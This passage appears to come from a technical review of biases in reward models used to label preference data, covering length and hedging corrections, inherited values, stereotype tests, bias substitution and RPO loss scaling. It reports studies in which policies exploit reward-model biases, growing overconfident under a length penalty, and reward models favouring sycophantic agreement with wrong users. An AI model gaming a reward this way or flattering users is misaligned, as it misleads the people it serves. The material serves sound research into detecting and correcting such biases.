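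Reward models may favor the style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues computed how probable 4,800 responses were under that model compared with the median of the other nine, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in strength, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The Llama-based Skywork model gave lower scores to text typical of two Llama 2 models. Qwen2.5 is newer, and this test can't rule out that it simply writes better. If the reward models do favor its style, this could bias datasets like the one Haldar and colleagues built, where the same Skywork model scored responses from four Qwen2.5 generators and one Llama.

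### Length balancing and length penalties

Length-balanced sampling changes which labelled pairs the policy trains on. Suppose the longer response wins 600 of 1,000 pairs. Randomly dropping 200 of those 600 leaves 400 pairs of each kind. Giving the 400 pairs won by the shorter response a weight of 1.5 achieves the same balance without losing data. However, balancing also removes any advantage that longer responses deserved.

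Chosen responses can be longer on average even when they are the longer response in only half the pairs. If they are 800 characters longer in half the pairs and 200 characters shorter in the other half, they are 300 characters longer on average. Developers should therefore also balance the size of the difference within each task. Neither Shinoda and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues include balanced sampling in their comparisons, so this recommendation is based on arithmetic and not on a measured gain.

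A length penalty changes the scores instead. Shinoda and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character, so a response with 500 extra characters lost half a point. They compared this with a 2024 method by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, which uses local regression to estimate the average score at each length and subtracts that average from the response's score. The table shows the results for both methods and for the neuron intervention discussed below, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy. The first two columns are AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent.

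| Labels | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 26.1 | 32.1 | 1,968 | 7.34 |
| GRM | 37.5 | 47.5 | 2,193 | 7.45 |
| GRM, length penalty | 44.5 | 40.2 | 1,571 | 7.29 |
| GRM, length regression | 39.8 | 47.6 | 2,119 | 7.58 |
| GRM, neuron intervention | 41.9 | 50.1 | 2,201 | 7.53 |
| FsfairX | 37.8 | 49.7 | 2,368 | 7.64 |
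| FsfairX, length penalty | 44.0 | 46.9 | 1,881 | 7.60 |
| FsfairX, length regression | 43.1 | 47.1 | 1,929 | 7.44 |
| FsfairX, neuron intervention | 39.5 | 51.2 | 2,345 | 7.62 |

The penalty gave the largest gains in length-controlled win rate, but the raw win rate fell. That fall is hard to interpret because the judge favors longer answers. With GRM, the penalty was clearly too strong. The longer response won in 25.7 percent of pairs, down from 54.9 percent, and the policy's answers became shorter than they were before DPO.

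The right penalty depends on the reward model's scale. Fein and colleagues report that the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 is 10.7 points for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and 2.8 points for Malik and colleagues' Llama model. Relative to that gap, a half-point penalty is almost four times as large for the Llama model.

The regression adapts to each model's scale, but it can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. For FsfairX, it raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split from 49.8 to 80.1 percent but lowered accuracy on the Easy split, where the correct response has the better style, from 88.4 to 59.6 percent. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent.

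The regression also pools responses to different prompts, whereas preference pairs compare responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues found that the regression reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across the pooled responses. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Developers checking a length correction should therefore measure the correlation separately for each prompt.

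### Removing a bias from the model's internal state

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal state before the final layer turns it into a score. For length, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the reward model on verbose and concise versions of correct answers, and record the internal state at the end of each text.
2. Subtract the average concise state from the average verbose one, then rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p associated with verbosity.
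3. For a new response with state h, replace h with h − α(p · h)p. When α is 1, this removes everything in h that points along p.
4. Compute the score from the corrected state.

If the final layer is linear with weights w, the correction lowers the score by α(p · h)(w · p). It therefore works like a length penalty that uses the model's internal measure of verbosity instead of a character count. When w · p is negative, as in a model that penalizes padding, the correction raises the scores of verbose responses.

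On the mathematics test, removing the length direction raised Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71.0 to 81.4 percent when the correct answers were verbose and barely changed it when they were concise. The Llama-based Skywork model gained only two points, which could be chance. Removing a hedging direction worked better, cutting the accuracy lost to hedging from 27.1 to 0.8 points for the Llama-based model.

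Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent after the length correction and didn't change after the hedging correction. But the hedging correction made the Llama-based Skywork model more likely to reward needless hedging. On MMLU questions it could answer, the model scored a direct correct answer above a hedged one 99.7 percent of the time before the correction and 65.4 percent after.

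Removing the length, hedging and answer-order directions together also cut the average score gap for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on RewardBench 2 from 10.7 to 5.5 points. A developer who trains a policy to match these gaps would need to choose the target scale again.

Fein and colleagues used the length-corrected models to pick the best of 64 responses, but didn't train a policy with them. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The method failed for sycophancy because it removed useful agreement along with the harmful kind. On the BigBench questions, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's agreement with wrong users fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. When the reward model was wrong and the user was right, its agreement fell from 57.0 to 16.8 percent.

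Shinoda and colleagues use 500 RewardBench examples to find the individual neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. They then hold those neurons, less than 2 percent of the total, at their median values for every response. Their causal reasoning is that two responses should get the scores they would have received if they had been equal in these features.

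With GRM's labels, the Llama policy improved on all three quality measures. The Gemma policy's length-controlled win rate rose by 0.4 points, but its raw win rate fell by 0.6 and its MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.89. It is also unclear whether less biased labels produced the gains. With FsfairX's labels, both of the Llama policy's win rates rose by about 1.5 points, although the longer response won about as often as before (63.4 percent of pairs, against 63.2).

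### Changing the reward model's training pairs

Developers who train their own reward model can correct the training data instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response showed a given bias, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of the new pairs per feature. Average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and RewardBench scores changed little. The drop came mainly from vagueness (22.7 points) and jargon (17.0 points). Conflict fell by only 3.4 points for length, well within the margin of error, and rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. Those two had needed little correction, since the reward models preferred structured responses about as often as people did and sycophantic ones less often.

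Wang and colleagues kept the original pairs but changed their weights. They first trained a Gemma-based 9-billion-parameter reward model on the Skywork data, then sampled many slightly different versions of its parameters. If the versions that fit a pair well also tend to do well on RM-Bench's Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. They estimated this effect for every pair, solved for weights that would raise accuracy on the Hard split while lowering it on the Easy split, and retrained the model with those weights.

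| Reward model | Easy | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Weights chosen by difficulty | 73.6 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Weights chosen by difficulty and domain | 82.0 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

These accuracies are averages over five training runs. Wang and colleagues chose the weights to change RM-Bench results, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent test, and accuracy fell there in both cases. Tracing the weights to individual pairs helped the researchers find a small group of pairs behind a drop in accuracy on safe requests that a model should answer. The same weights also reduced bias in Gemma models of 2 and 27 billion parameters. The 56.6 percent accuracy on the Hard split is still well below the scores of both 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on much more data that was also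 more carefully curated.

### Does correcting one bias strengthen another?

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias can introduce another, because surface features are correlated. Suppose a hedged answer has 120 tokens, a direct one has 100, and a reward model gives both a score of 5. A penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens lowers the scores to 0.2 and 1.0. The penalty targets length, but a policy can now earn more reward by dropping its hedges.

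To test this, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of length penalty. The results are averages over four runs:

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Mean length (tokens) | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

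The heavier penalty made the policy more overconfident on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, while accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions held steady. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to their levels before training, so the penalty caused the change.

It is less certain whether the policy was exploiting a bias toward confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and 0.15 of that 0.19 increase came from lower accuracy. A heavy penalty that damaged factual answers for some other reason would produce much the same pattern. The accuracy estimate at the heaviest penalty is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 0.29 to 0.52. Sycophancy didn't change significantly. The experiment covers one small policy and one reward model, with responses capped at 256 tokens during training.

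Offline training provides weaker evidence of substitution. When Shinoda and colleagues applied the length penalty to GRM, the Gemma policy's average rose from 0.50 to 0.66 exclamation marks per response. But the penalty had made the labels less favorable to exclamation marks, and with FsfairX the policy's use of them didn't change. The increase could be substitution or ordinary variation between training runs.

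Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a benchmark of fixed responses can't always detect substitution, even with perfect knowledge of which responses are better. The effect of a correction depends on what the policy tends to write. They construct four starting policies for which the corrected reward model has the same benchmark results, but the outcomes range from success to harm. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

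They advise comparing policies trained with and without the correction, measuring both quality and features that the correction didn't target. They reviewed 30 published works on bias correction and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed better policies but didn't track the other features. The review includes the method from *One Bias After Another*, which shares three authors with this paper.

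### A test to run on any reward model

A developer can measure a surface bias directly by holding the content of a response fixed and changing one feature:

1. Draw about 200 responses from the dataset that needs labels.
2. Make two versions of each, one with the feature and one without. A script can add or remove bold text and exclamation marks. For length or jargon, a language model can strengthen the feature and then remove it again, as in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Their published prompt for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery, so it needs replacing.
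3. Read a sample to confirm that the facts and the final answer haven't changed. Check other features too, since adding a list often adds length.
4. Score both versions with the same prompt and chat template, and subtract the score without the feature from the score with it.
5. Report the average difference, its standard error, and how often the version with the feature scored higher.
6. Ask people to compare some of the pairs without seeing the scores. A preference that people share may not need correcting.

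A developer can test a reward model for sycophancy by adding a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt and measuring how much this narrows the score gap between the correct answer and the suggested one.

Suppose bold text raises scores by 0.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Over 200 responses, the standard error is 3 / √200, or about 0.21, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.3. If the median score gap in the dataset is 4, the average effect of bold text is almost a quarter of the median gap. Labels are most at risk on pairs with a gap below about 0.9 in which only the chosen response uses bold text, because removing the formatting could reverse them.

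## Values and social views carried over from the base model

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it can have preferences that don't come from its preference data. A length bias, by contrast, often has a visible source in that data. The base model's pretraining text is many orders of magnitude larger than any preference dataset, and the reward model retains much of what the base model learned from it.

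A dataset of preference pairs mostly about coding and mathematics gives little indication of whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love". Many ways of scoring those two words would fit the pairs equally well, and the scores a reward model learns depend partly on how its base model already represents the words.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced exhaustive token search, a way to look for such preferences. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word, word fragment or symbol that a language model handles as one unit. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma about 256,000. Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring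 single-token answers.

One developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the Llama-based model gave its highest to "freedom". Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals" in the Llama-based model. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected responses in the preference data, so this bias may not come from the base model.

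Across all ten models, the evidence for a base-model effect was weak. Alone, base model accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how similarly two models ranked the tokens. When the regression also included RewardBench rank, the coefficient was 0.05 for base model and 0.69 for rank.

### Agency and communion in ten reward models

The follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), measured the difference between "love" and "freedom" more systematically. It used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list contains words about agency (the pursuit of individual goals), such as "success" and "ability". Another contains words about communion (relationships with others), such as "family" and "friendship". Together the lists contain 963 words, and the main comparison used the nouns.

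The ten reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and came from five developers. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. The researchers scored the words as answers to 54 differently worded prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just higher scores for certain words regardless of the prompt. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

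The Gemma-based and Llama-based models both favored communion words over agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the Llama-based models did so less strongly. The Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

Christian and colleagues found further differences using a dictionary of moral terms. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. A model that ranks "obedience" highly for both prompts may simply give that word high scores regardless of the question.

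### The same training on different base models

The ten public reward models vary in many ways besides their base model, so the researchers checked whether the difference was present before any reward model training. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 of the nouns and found the same pattern in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

They also looked for the words that best distinguish the two families. The log ratio behind the implicit reward can compare any two language models, but very unlikely tokens distort it. If one model gives a meaningless symbol a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9, even though neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

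score = ½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p)

p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. The meaningless symbol now scores almost zero, while a word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 scores 0.44. On the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest of all the shared tokens, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion).

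The most direct evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same data, loss and settings for both. The researchers trained one pair on about 77,000 preferences from version 0.2 of the Skywork data. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The preference data made the models more alike, because the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

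To test whether more data would close the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models, the researchers trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data had little effect, but adding more of it narrowed the gap, which had largely disappeared at around 100,000 pairs.

Two other results suggest that 100,000 pairs isn't a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the other two remained at 106,000 pairs. The GRM reward models also differed clearly after more than 630,000 preferences. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text and may preserve its values too, but no experiment separated the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of data.

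The gap may also have persisted partly because the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They didn't test whether full fine-tuning removes more of the difference. The study also didn't include any Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on 26 million pairs, far more than the largest amount tested. The trend suggests that this much data would shrink the gap, but the GRM result is a reason to check whether it does.

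### What one-word answers can show

One-word answers don't differ in length, formatting or reasoning, so a difference in score has few possible causes other than the word itself. This makes them good evidence that a preference exists, but poor evidence of how much it affects a preference dataset.

Reward models are trained on full responses, so a single word is unusual input and can get an odd score. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used the ten models to rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. "Unconditional love" came first for five models, "Sports bra" for one and the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for another.

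When a reward model scores a full response, its inherited values are only one of the things that affect the score. If someone asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near an ailing parent, a Llama-based reward model might lean toward the answer that stresses independence, but it could easily score the other answer higher if that answer were clearer or more sympathetic.

Finally, the study compares word ranks, and a tiny change in score can move a word up thousands of places in a vocabulary. Ranks therefore don't show how many chosen and rejected labels would switch if the developer used a different base model.

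The 2025 study also looked at longer answers, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. Answers built around "LOVE" and "LIFE" again scored highly. However, the search covered only one Gemma-based model, and many of the results were ungrammatical strings that no policy would normally write.

### Whose opinions do reward models match?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares reward models with survey respondents. One of its datasets, OpinionQA, contains 493 questions from Pew Research surveys in the United States, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Seven reward models from 2023 scored every answer option. Elle used a softmax to convert each model's scores into percentages, then measured how closely these matched the share of people who chose each option, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

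On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries, the match with respondents overall ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the model. These figures are hard to interpret because they depend on the scale of the scores. For example, if 40, 35 and 25 percent of people choose three ordered options, a reward model with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 gets a match of 0.96 on the measure Elle uses for ordered answers. Multiplying its scores by 20 leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the match to 0.65. A reward model can therefore match a divided public well merely because its scores are close together.

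Elle puts more weight on which groups each model matched best. The seven models agreed fairly well on this, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, and came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Agreement was strong for groups defined by income (0.91) and political party (0.83) but almost absent for citizenship (0.05). Closely spaced scores could again explain part of the agreement, since they would favor whichever groups are most evenly divided. The study also doesn't separate the base model's influence from that of the preference data.

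Instructions can change a language model's answers, but describing the intended audience in the prompt did not reliably correct reward models in Elle's tests. The tests used three kinds of description: a short biography, a request for an answer from a member of the group, and a survey question that states the person's group. The effects were small, at 0.06 to 0.15, and most models matched the target group better without the added text. On a test of stereotypes, the descriptions made two of the five models more likely to reward stereotyped sentences. More recent reward models may follow such instructions better, but that isn't a safe assumption.

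### Stereotypes and RewardBench rank

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, by Ghazaryan and Dönmez, tests newer models to see whether those ranked high on RewardBench show less social bias. It examines five reward models closely and checks the patterns against a pool of 27.

For stereotypes, the study uses StereoSet, which gives a short context and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated sentence. For gender, it uses WinoGender, whose paired sentences differ only in their pronouns. The table converts the study's log-odds to percentages:

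| Reward model | RewardBench | Prefers anti-stereotype to stereotype (%) | Prefers unrelated sentence to stereotype (%) | Prefers female to male version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.0 | 47 | 9 | 47 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 92.8 | 49 | 13 | 27 |
| ArmoRM | 90.5 | 46 | 13 | 51 |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 59 | 56 | 60 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 45 | 5 | 65 |

The Skywork model chose the anti-stereotype in 49 percent of pairs overall, which is near neutral only because opposite biases cancel out. The rate was 57 percent for pairs about race and 60 percent for religion, but 42 percent for professions and 36 percent for gender. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the larger pool, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite.

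A reward model can show little gender bias on one test and a lot on another. ArmoRM treated male and female pronouns almost equally, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models. InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes most often, but that isn't necessarily a good sign, because it also chose an irrelevant sentence over a coherent stereotyped one more than half the time.

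These results depend on the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez explicitly asked for a continuation, InternLM2-7B chose the irrelevant sentence in only about 13 percent of pairs, and the Skywork model's preference for male pronouns shrank by more than half on the log-odds scale. A developer should therefore run such tests with prompts like those in the dataset.

RewardBench scores were available for 24 of the 27 models. They correlated strongly (0.80) with average accuracy on tests of safety, moral norms and ethics. They also correlated with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was negative but could be due to chance (−0.37), and there was almost no correlation with the size of the bias on WinoGender (−0.09).

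Even the correlations for race and religion seem to reflect differences between base-model families. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only with others from the same family, both correlations fell to about zero. They conclude that base-model family predicts these results better than benchmark rank does. This is consistent with reward models inheriting social views but doesn't prove that they do, because models from one family also tend to share training data and release dates.

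### From biased scores to biased policies

None of the studies described so far in this section trained a policy. Christian and colleagues write that the bias shows up in the behavior of downstream language models, but their evidence is the reward models' highest-scoring words.

In theory, these biases should have some effect. Under the objective from the opening section, a bias that adds 0.2 points to one response's score multiplies its odds relative to another response by about 1.2 when β is 1 and by about 7 when β is 0.1. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about errors caused by the state of human raters, and notes that the size of the effect in real systems has not yet been measured. In ordinary DPO, a bias of 0.2 matters only if it changes which response is marked as chosen or which pairs pass a filter.

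Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, traced a social bias from preference labels to the policy. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They flipped a growing share of the preference labels toward the gender stereotype, trained reward models on the labels, and fine-tuned policies on the responses that scored highest. With standard reward models, the policies made more stereotyped job recommendations as the share of flipped labels rose. They also made more stereotyped film recommendations, although the training had not covered films. The pattern was similar for policies based on GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B.

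The bias barely spread when the researchers replaced the standard reward model with a weighted sum of scores on a written rubric. The rubric could penalize treating men and women differently, but none of its items specified which group should benefit, so the reward model had little way to learn the stereotype.

This is good evidence that a reward model can pass a social bias on to a policy. But the researchers added the bias to the labels, and it may have been stronger and more consistent than any bias a reward model inherits from pretraining.

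Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* that the choice of base model and pretraining data had a more persistent effect on policies' values during post-training than the choice of feedback dataset or alignment method. That finding concerns the policy's own base model, which passes on its values directly, without any reward model. Isolating the reward model's contribution would require training the same policy on labels from reward models that differ only in their base model. No study covered here has done so.

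Choosing a base model for the reward model involves a trade-off. Malik and colleagues got better results from PPO when the reward model and the policy shared a lineage. However, a reward model that inherited the same values as the policy is unlikely to correct them, and Fein and colleagues warn that it may also overrate the policy's familiar phrasing. A developer could label the data with a reward model from the policy's own family and check the labels with one from another family.

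### Comparing reward models built on different base models

The check is to score the same preference pairs with both reward models and read the pairs they rank differently. It works best when the models share their training data, so that the base model is the main difference. The Llama-based and Qwen-based 8-billion-parameter models from Skywork-Reward-V2 meet this condition. The check compares rankings within each pair because the two models' raw scores aren't comparable.

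Any two reward models disagree on some pairs, so the developer also needs a baseline from two models with the same base family, such as the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen versions. These invented figures show what a difference might look like:

| Type of prompt | Llama-based and Qwen-based models disagree (%) | Two Qwen-based models disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 12 | 11 |
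| General information | 16 | 14 |
| Personal advice | 29 | 15 |

Here the choice of base model seems to matter mainly for personal advice. The developer should start with pairs where the two models prefer opposite responses, each by a margin that is wide for that model. Reading roughly 100 of these pairs with the scores hidden should show whether the responses differ in values or in something more ordinary, such as accuracy. The two Skywork models differ considerably in accuracy on RM-Bench, so many of their disagreements will be mistakes by one of them.

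If the disagreements follow a pattern, such as one model repeatedly scoring independence above family ties, there may be no correct label. The developer can ask people from the intended audience to label those pairs, or leave them out of training.

This comparison can't detect a bias that both models share, and the gender stereotype results suggest that shared biases are common. The developer can test for them by changing only the names and pronouns in a few hundred prompts or responses and checking whether the scores change.

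## Turning scores into scaled training targets

DPO gives a narrow win and an overwhelming one the same label. When a reward model has scored both responses, the developer also knows the gap between their scores, and several methods use that gap in training. They all need a multiplier that converts reward-model points into units the policy can match.

### Reward-aware Preference Optimization

Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) first appeared in NVIDIA's 2024 technical report on its Nemotron-4 340B models. Sun and colleagues later generalized it into the framework mentioned in the opening section. RPO trains the policy to satisfy

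implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected = η · (score of chosen − score of rejected)

The right-hand side is the scaled reward target, and η (eta) is the target scale. Write z for the gap in implicit reward and t for the target. Training minimizes a distance between them, and Sun and colleagues study two distances:

squared distance = ½ · (z − t)²

backward KL = σ(t) · log(σ(t) / σ(z)) + (1 − σ(t)) · log((1 − σ(t)) / (1 − σ(z)))

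The backward KL version converts z and t into preference probabilities and measures the distance between them. This distance and the squared distance are both zero when z equals t, but they push z toward t with different strength. The push from the squared distance is t − z, which grows without limit as t grows. The push from backward KL is σ(t) − σ(z), which is at most 0.5 at the start of training.

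Several older methods are special cases:

| Method | Distance | Target t |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Backward KL | Infinite |
| cDPO | Backward KL | log(c / (1 − c)), where c is the probability that the label is right |
| IPO | Squared | ½ for every pair |
| Distilled DPO | Squared | η times the score gap |

With an infinite target, σ(t) is 1, so the second term of the backward KL vanishes and the first becomes −log σ(z), which is the DPO loss. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) sets a finite target, so training stops widening a pair's margin once it reaches that target. But the target is the same for every pair, so IPO, like DPO, doesn't use the score gap. Of the four, only distilled DPO uses the size of the gap.

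### Why the final policy depends on eta divided by beta

Let L(y) be the log of the policy's probability for a response y divided by the reference model's, so that the implicit reward is β · L(y). If training fits every gap exactly, then any two responses to the same prompt satisfy

β · (L(y₁) − L(y₂)) = η · (r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Dividing by β and rearranging gives

L(y₁) − (η/β) · r(y₁) = L(y₂) − (η/β) · r(y₂)

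The quantity L(y) − (η/β) · r(y) therefore has the same value for every response to the prompt. Calling that value −log Z(x) and solving for the policy gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(η · r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This is the solution of the KL-penalized objective from the opening section, with every score multiplied by η. η and β appear only as the ratio η/β, so training with η = 1 and β = 0.1 has the same target policy as training with η = 0.1 and β = 0.01.

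The derivation assumes that the fitted pairs connect all possible responses to a prompt. With only one pair per prompt, the data determine the relative probability of those two responses, and the probabilities of other responses depend on how the network generalizes.

How training reaches that policy also depends on η and β separately. For a pair with score gap g, let h be the log-ratio gap, L(chosen) − L(rejected). The squared distance is ½β² · (h − (η/β) · g)². If η/β stays fixed, changing β only multiplies the whole loss by a constant. Sun and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which largely cancels such constants because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. They therefore fixed η at 1 for the squared distance and tuned only β.

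Backward KL behaves differently because the sigmoid flattens wide targets. For two pairs with score gaps of 1 and 4, and η/β held at 10, setting η = 1 gives initial pushes of 0.23 and 0.48, so the wider pair counts about twice as much. With η = 0.1, the pushes are 0.025 and 0.099, so it counts about four times as much. Backward KL therefore weights pairs by their score gaps when η is small, as the squared distance does, and weights them almost equally when η is large, as DPO does. This weighting affects the result because most training runs end before the policy has fitted every gap.

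### A worked example

The dataset of Haldar and colleagues supplies two realistic gaps between a prompt's best and worst responses: the median, 17.93, and the 5th percentile, 4.88. The table shows what two values of η do to these gaps when β is 0.1:

| Score gap | η | Target t | Target preference probability | Log-ratio gap needed | Initial push, backward KL | Initial push, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
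| 17.93 | 1 | 17.93 | 0.99999998 | 179.3 | 0.50 | 17.93 |
| 4.88 | 1 | 4.88 | 0.99 | 48.8 | 0.49 | 4.88 |
| 17.93 | 0.1 | 1.79 | 0.86 | 17.9 | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| 4.88 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 4.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |

At η = 1, the backward KL version barely distinguishes the two pairs. Both targets are close to 1, so the label is effectively binary, and both initial pushes are close to DPO's 0.5. At η = 0.1, the initial push for the pair with the wider score gap is three times that for the other pair.

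The log-ratio gap shows how much the policy would have to change. A gap of 179.3 multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 10⁷⁸. If the whole change came from making a 300-token rejected response less likely, each token's probability would have to fall by about 45 percent on average. At η = 0.1, it would have to fall by 6 percent, and the odds would still rise by a factor of about 60 million, or about 130 for the narrower pair.

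An η of 0.1 isn't right for every reward model, and a value that suits one can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more for another. Sun and colleagues searched values from 1 to 100 for offline backward KL, with β between 0.001 and 0.01. Their reward model's scores seem to lie much closer together. The starting 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 5.28, and a DPO-trained policy that beat it on 70.5 percent of prompts averaged only 5.50.

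### Matching the gaps against plain DPO

Sun and colleagues compared these losses in the simulation described earlier, where a 340-billion-parameter reward model defines the correct scores. They sampled responses to 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, chose the highest-scoring response to each, and rejected a random one. The figures are the percentages of prompts on which the trained policy scored higher than its starting model:

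| Loss | 8B policy, chatbot prompts | 8B policy, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B policy, chatbot prompts | 70B policy, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| RPO, backward KL | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| RPO, squared distance | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter results are averages over three runs with 95 percent intervals, and the 70-billion-parameter results come from single runs.

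Backward KL only matched DPO, and the squared distance did clearly worse, even though these conditions should have favoured the methods that use score gaps. The gaps were correct by definition, and the same reward model scored the results. Sun and colleagues report the range of η they searched but not the value they selected. If that value was large, their backward KL runs were close to DPO anyway. Training on four responses per prompt instead of two made no significant difference.

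The choice of distance also mattered in online training. With four responses per prompt, the backward KL version applies a softmax to the scaled scores and another to the implicit rewards, then weights each response's update by the difference between its two softmax values, which always lies between −1 and 1. The squared version is equivalent to REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others. On AlpacaEval prompts, backward KL won 77.9 percent of comparisons and the squared version won 74.8 percent at 8 billion parameters. At 70 billion, they won 85.5 and 76.1 percent. Several squared runs crashed during training, but every backward KL run stayed stable.

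### One constant or a standard deviation

The simplest way to set the scale is to multiply every score gap by one constant, η. If η is the multiplier fitted to human votes, as described in the section on checking labels, then σ(t) estimates how often people prefer the chosen response. Beta then determines how strongly the policy acts on that preference. Multiplying by a constant keeps the relative sizes of all the gaps, including any that are wrong.

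Dividing by a standard deviation makes settings easier to reuse with another reward model. Using one standard deviation for the whole dataset still amounts to a constant η, equal to 1 divided by that standard deviation. The developer should compute it from score gaps, or from scores with each prompt's average subtracted, because raw scores also vary between prompts. If half of the raw scores' variance lies between prompts, which is within the range that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured, the raw standard deviation is 1.4 times the within-prompt one, and using it makes the targets about 30 percent smaller.

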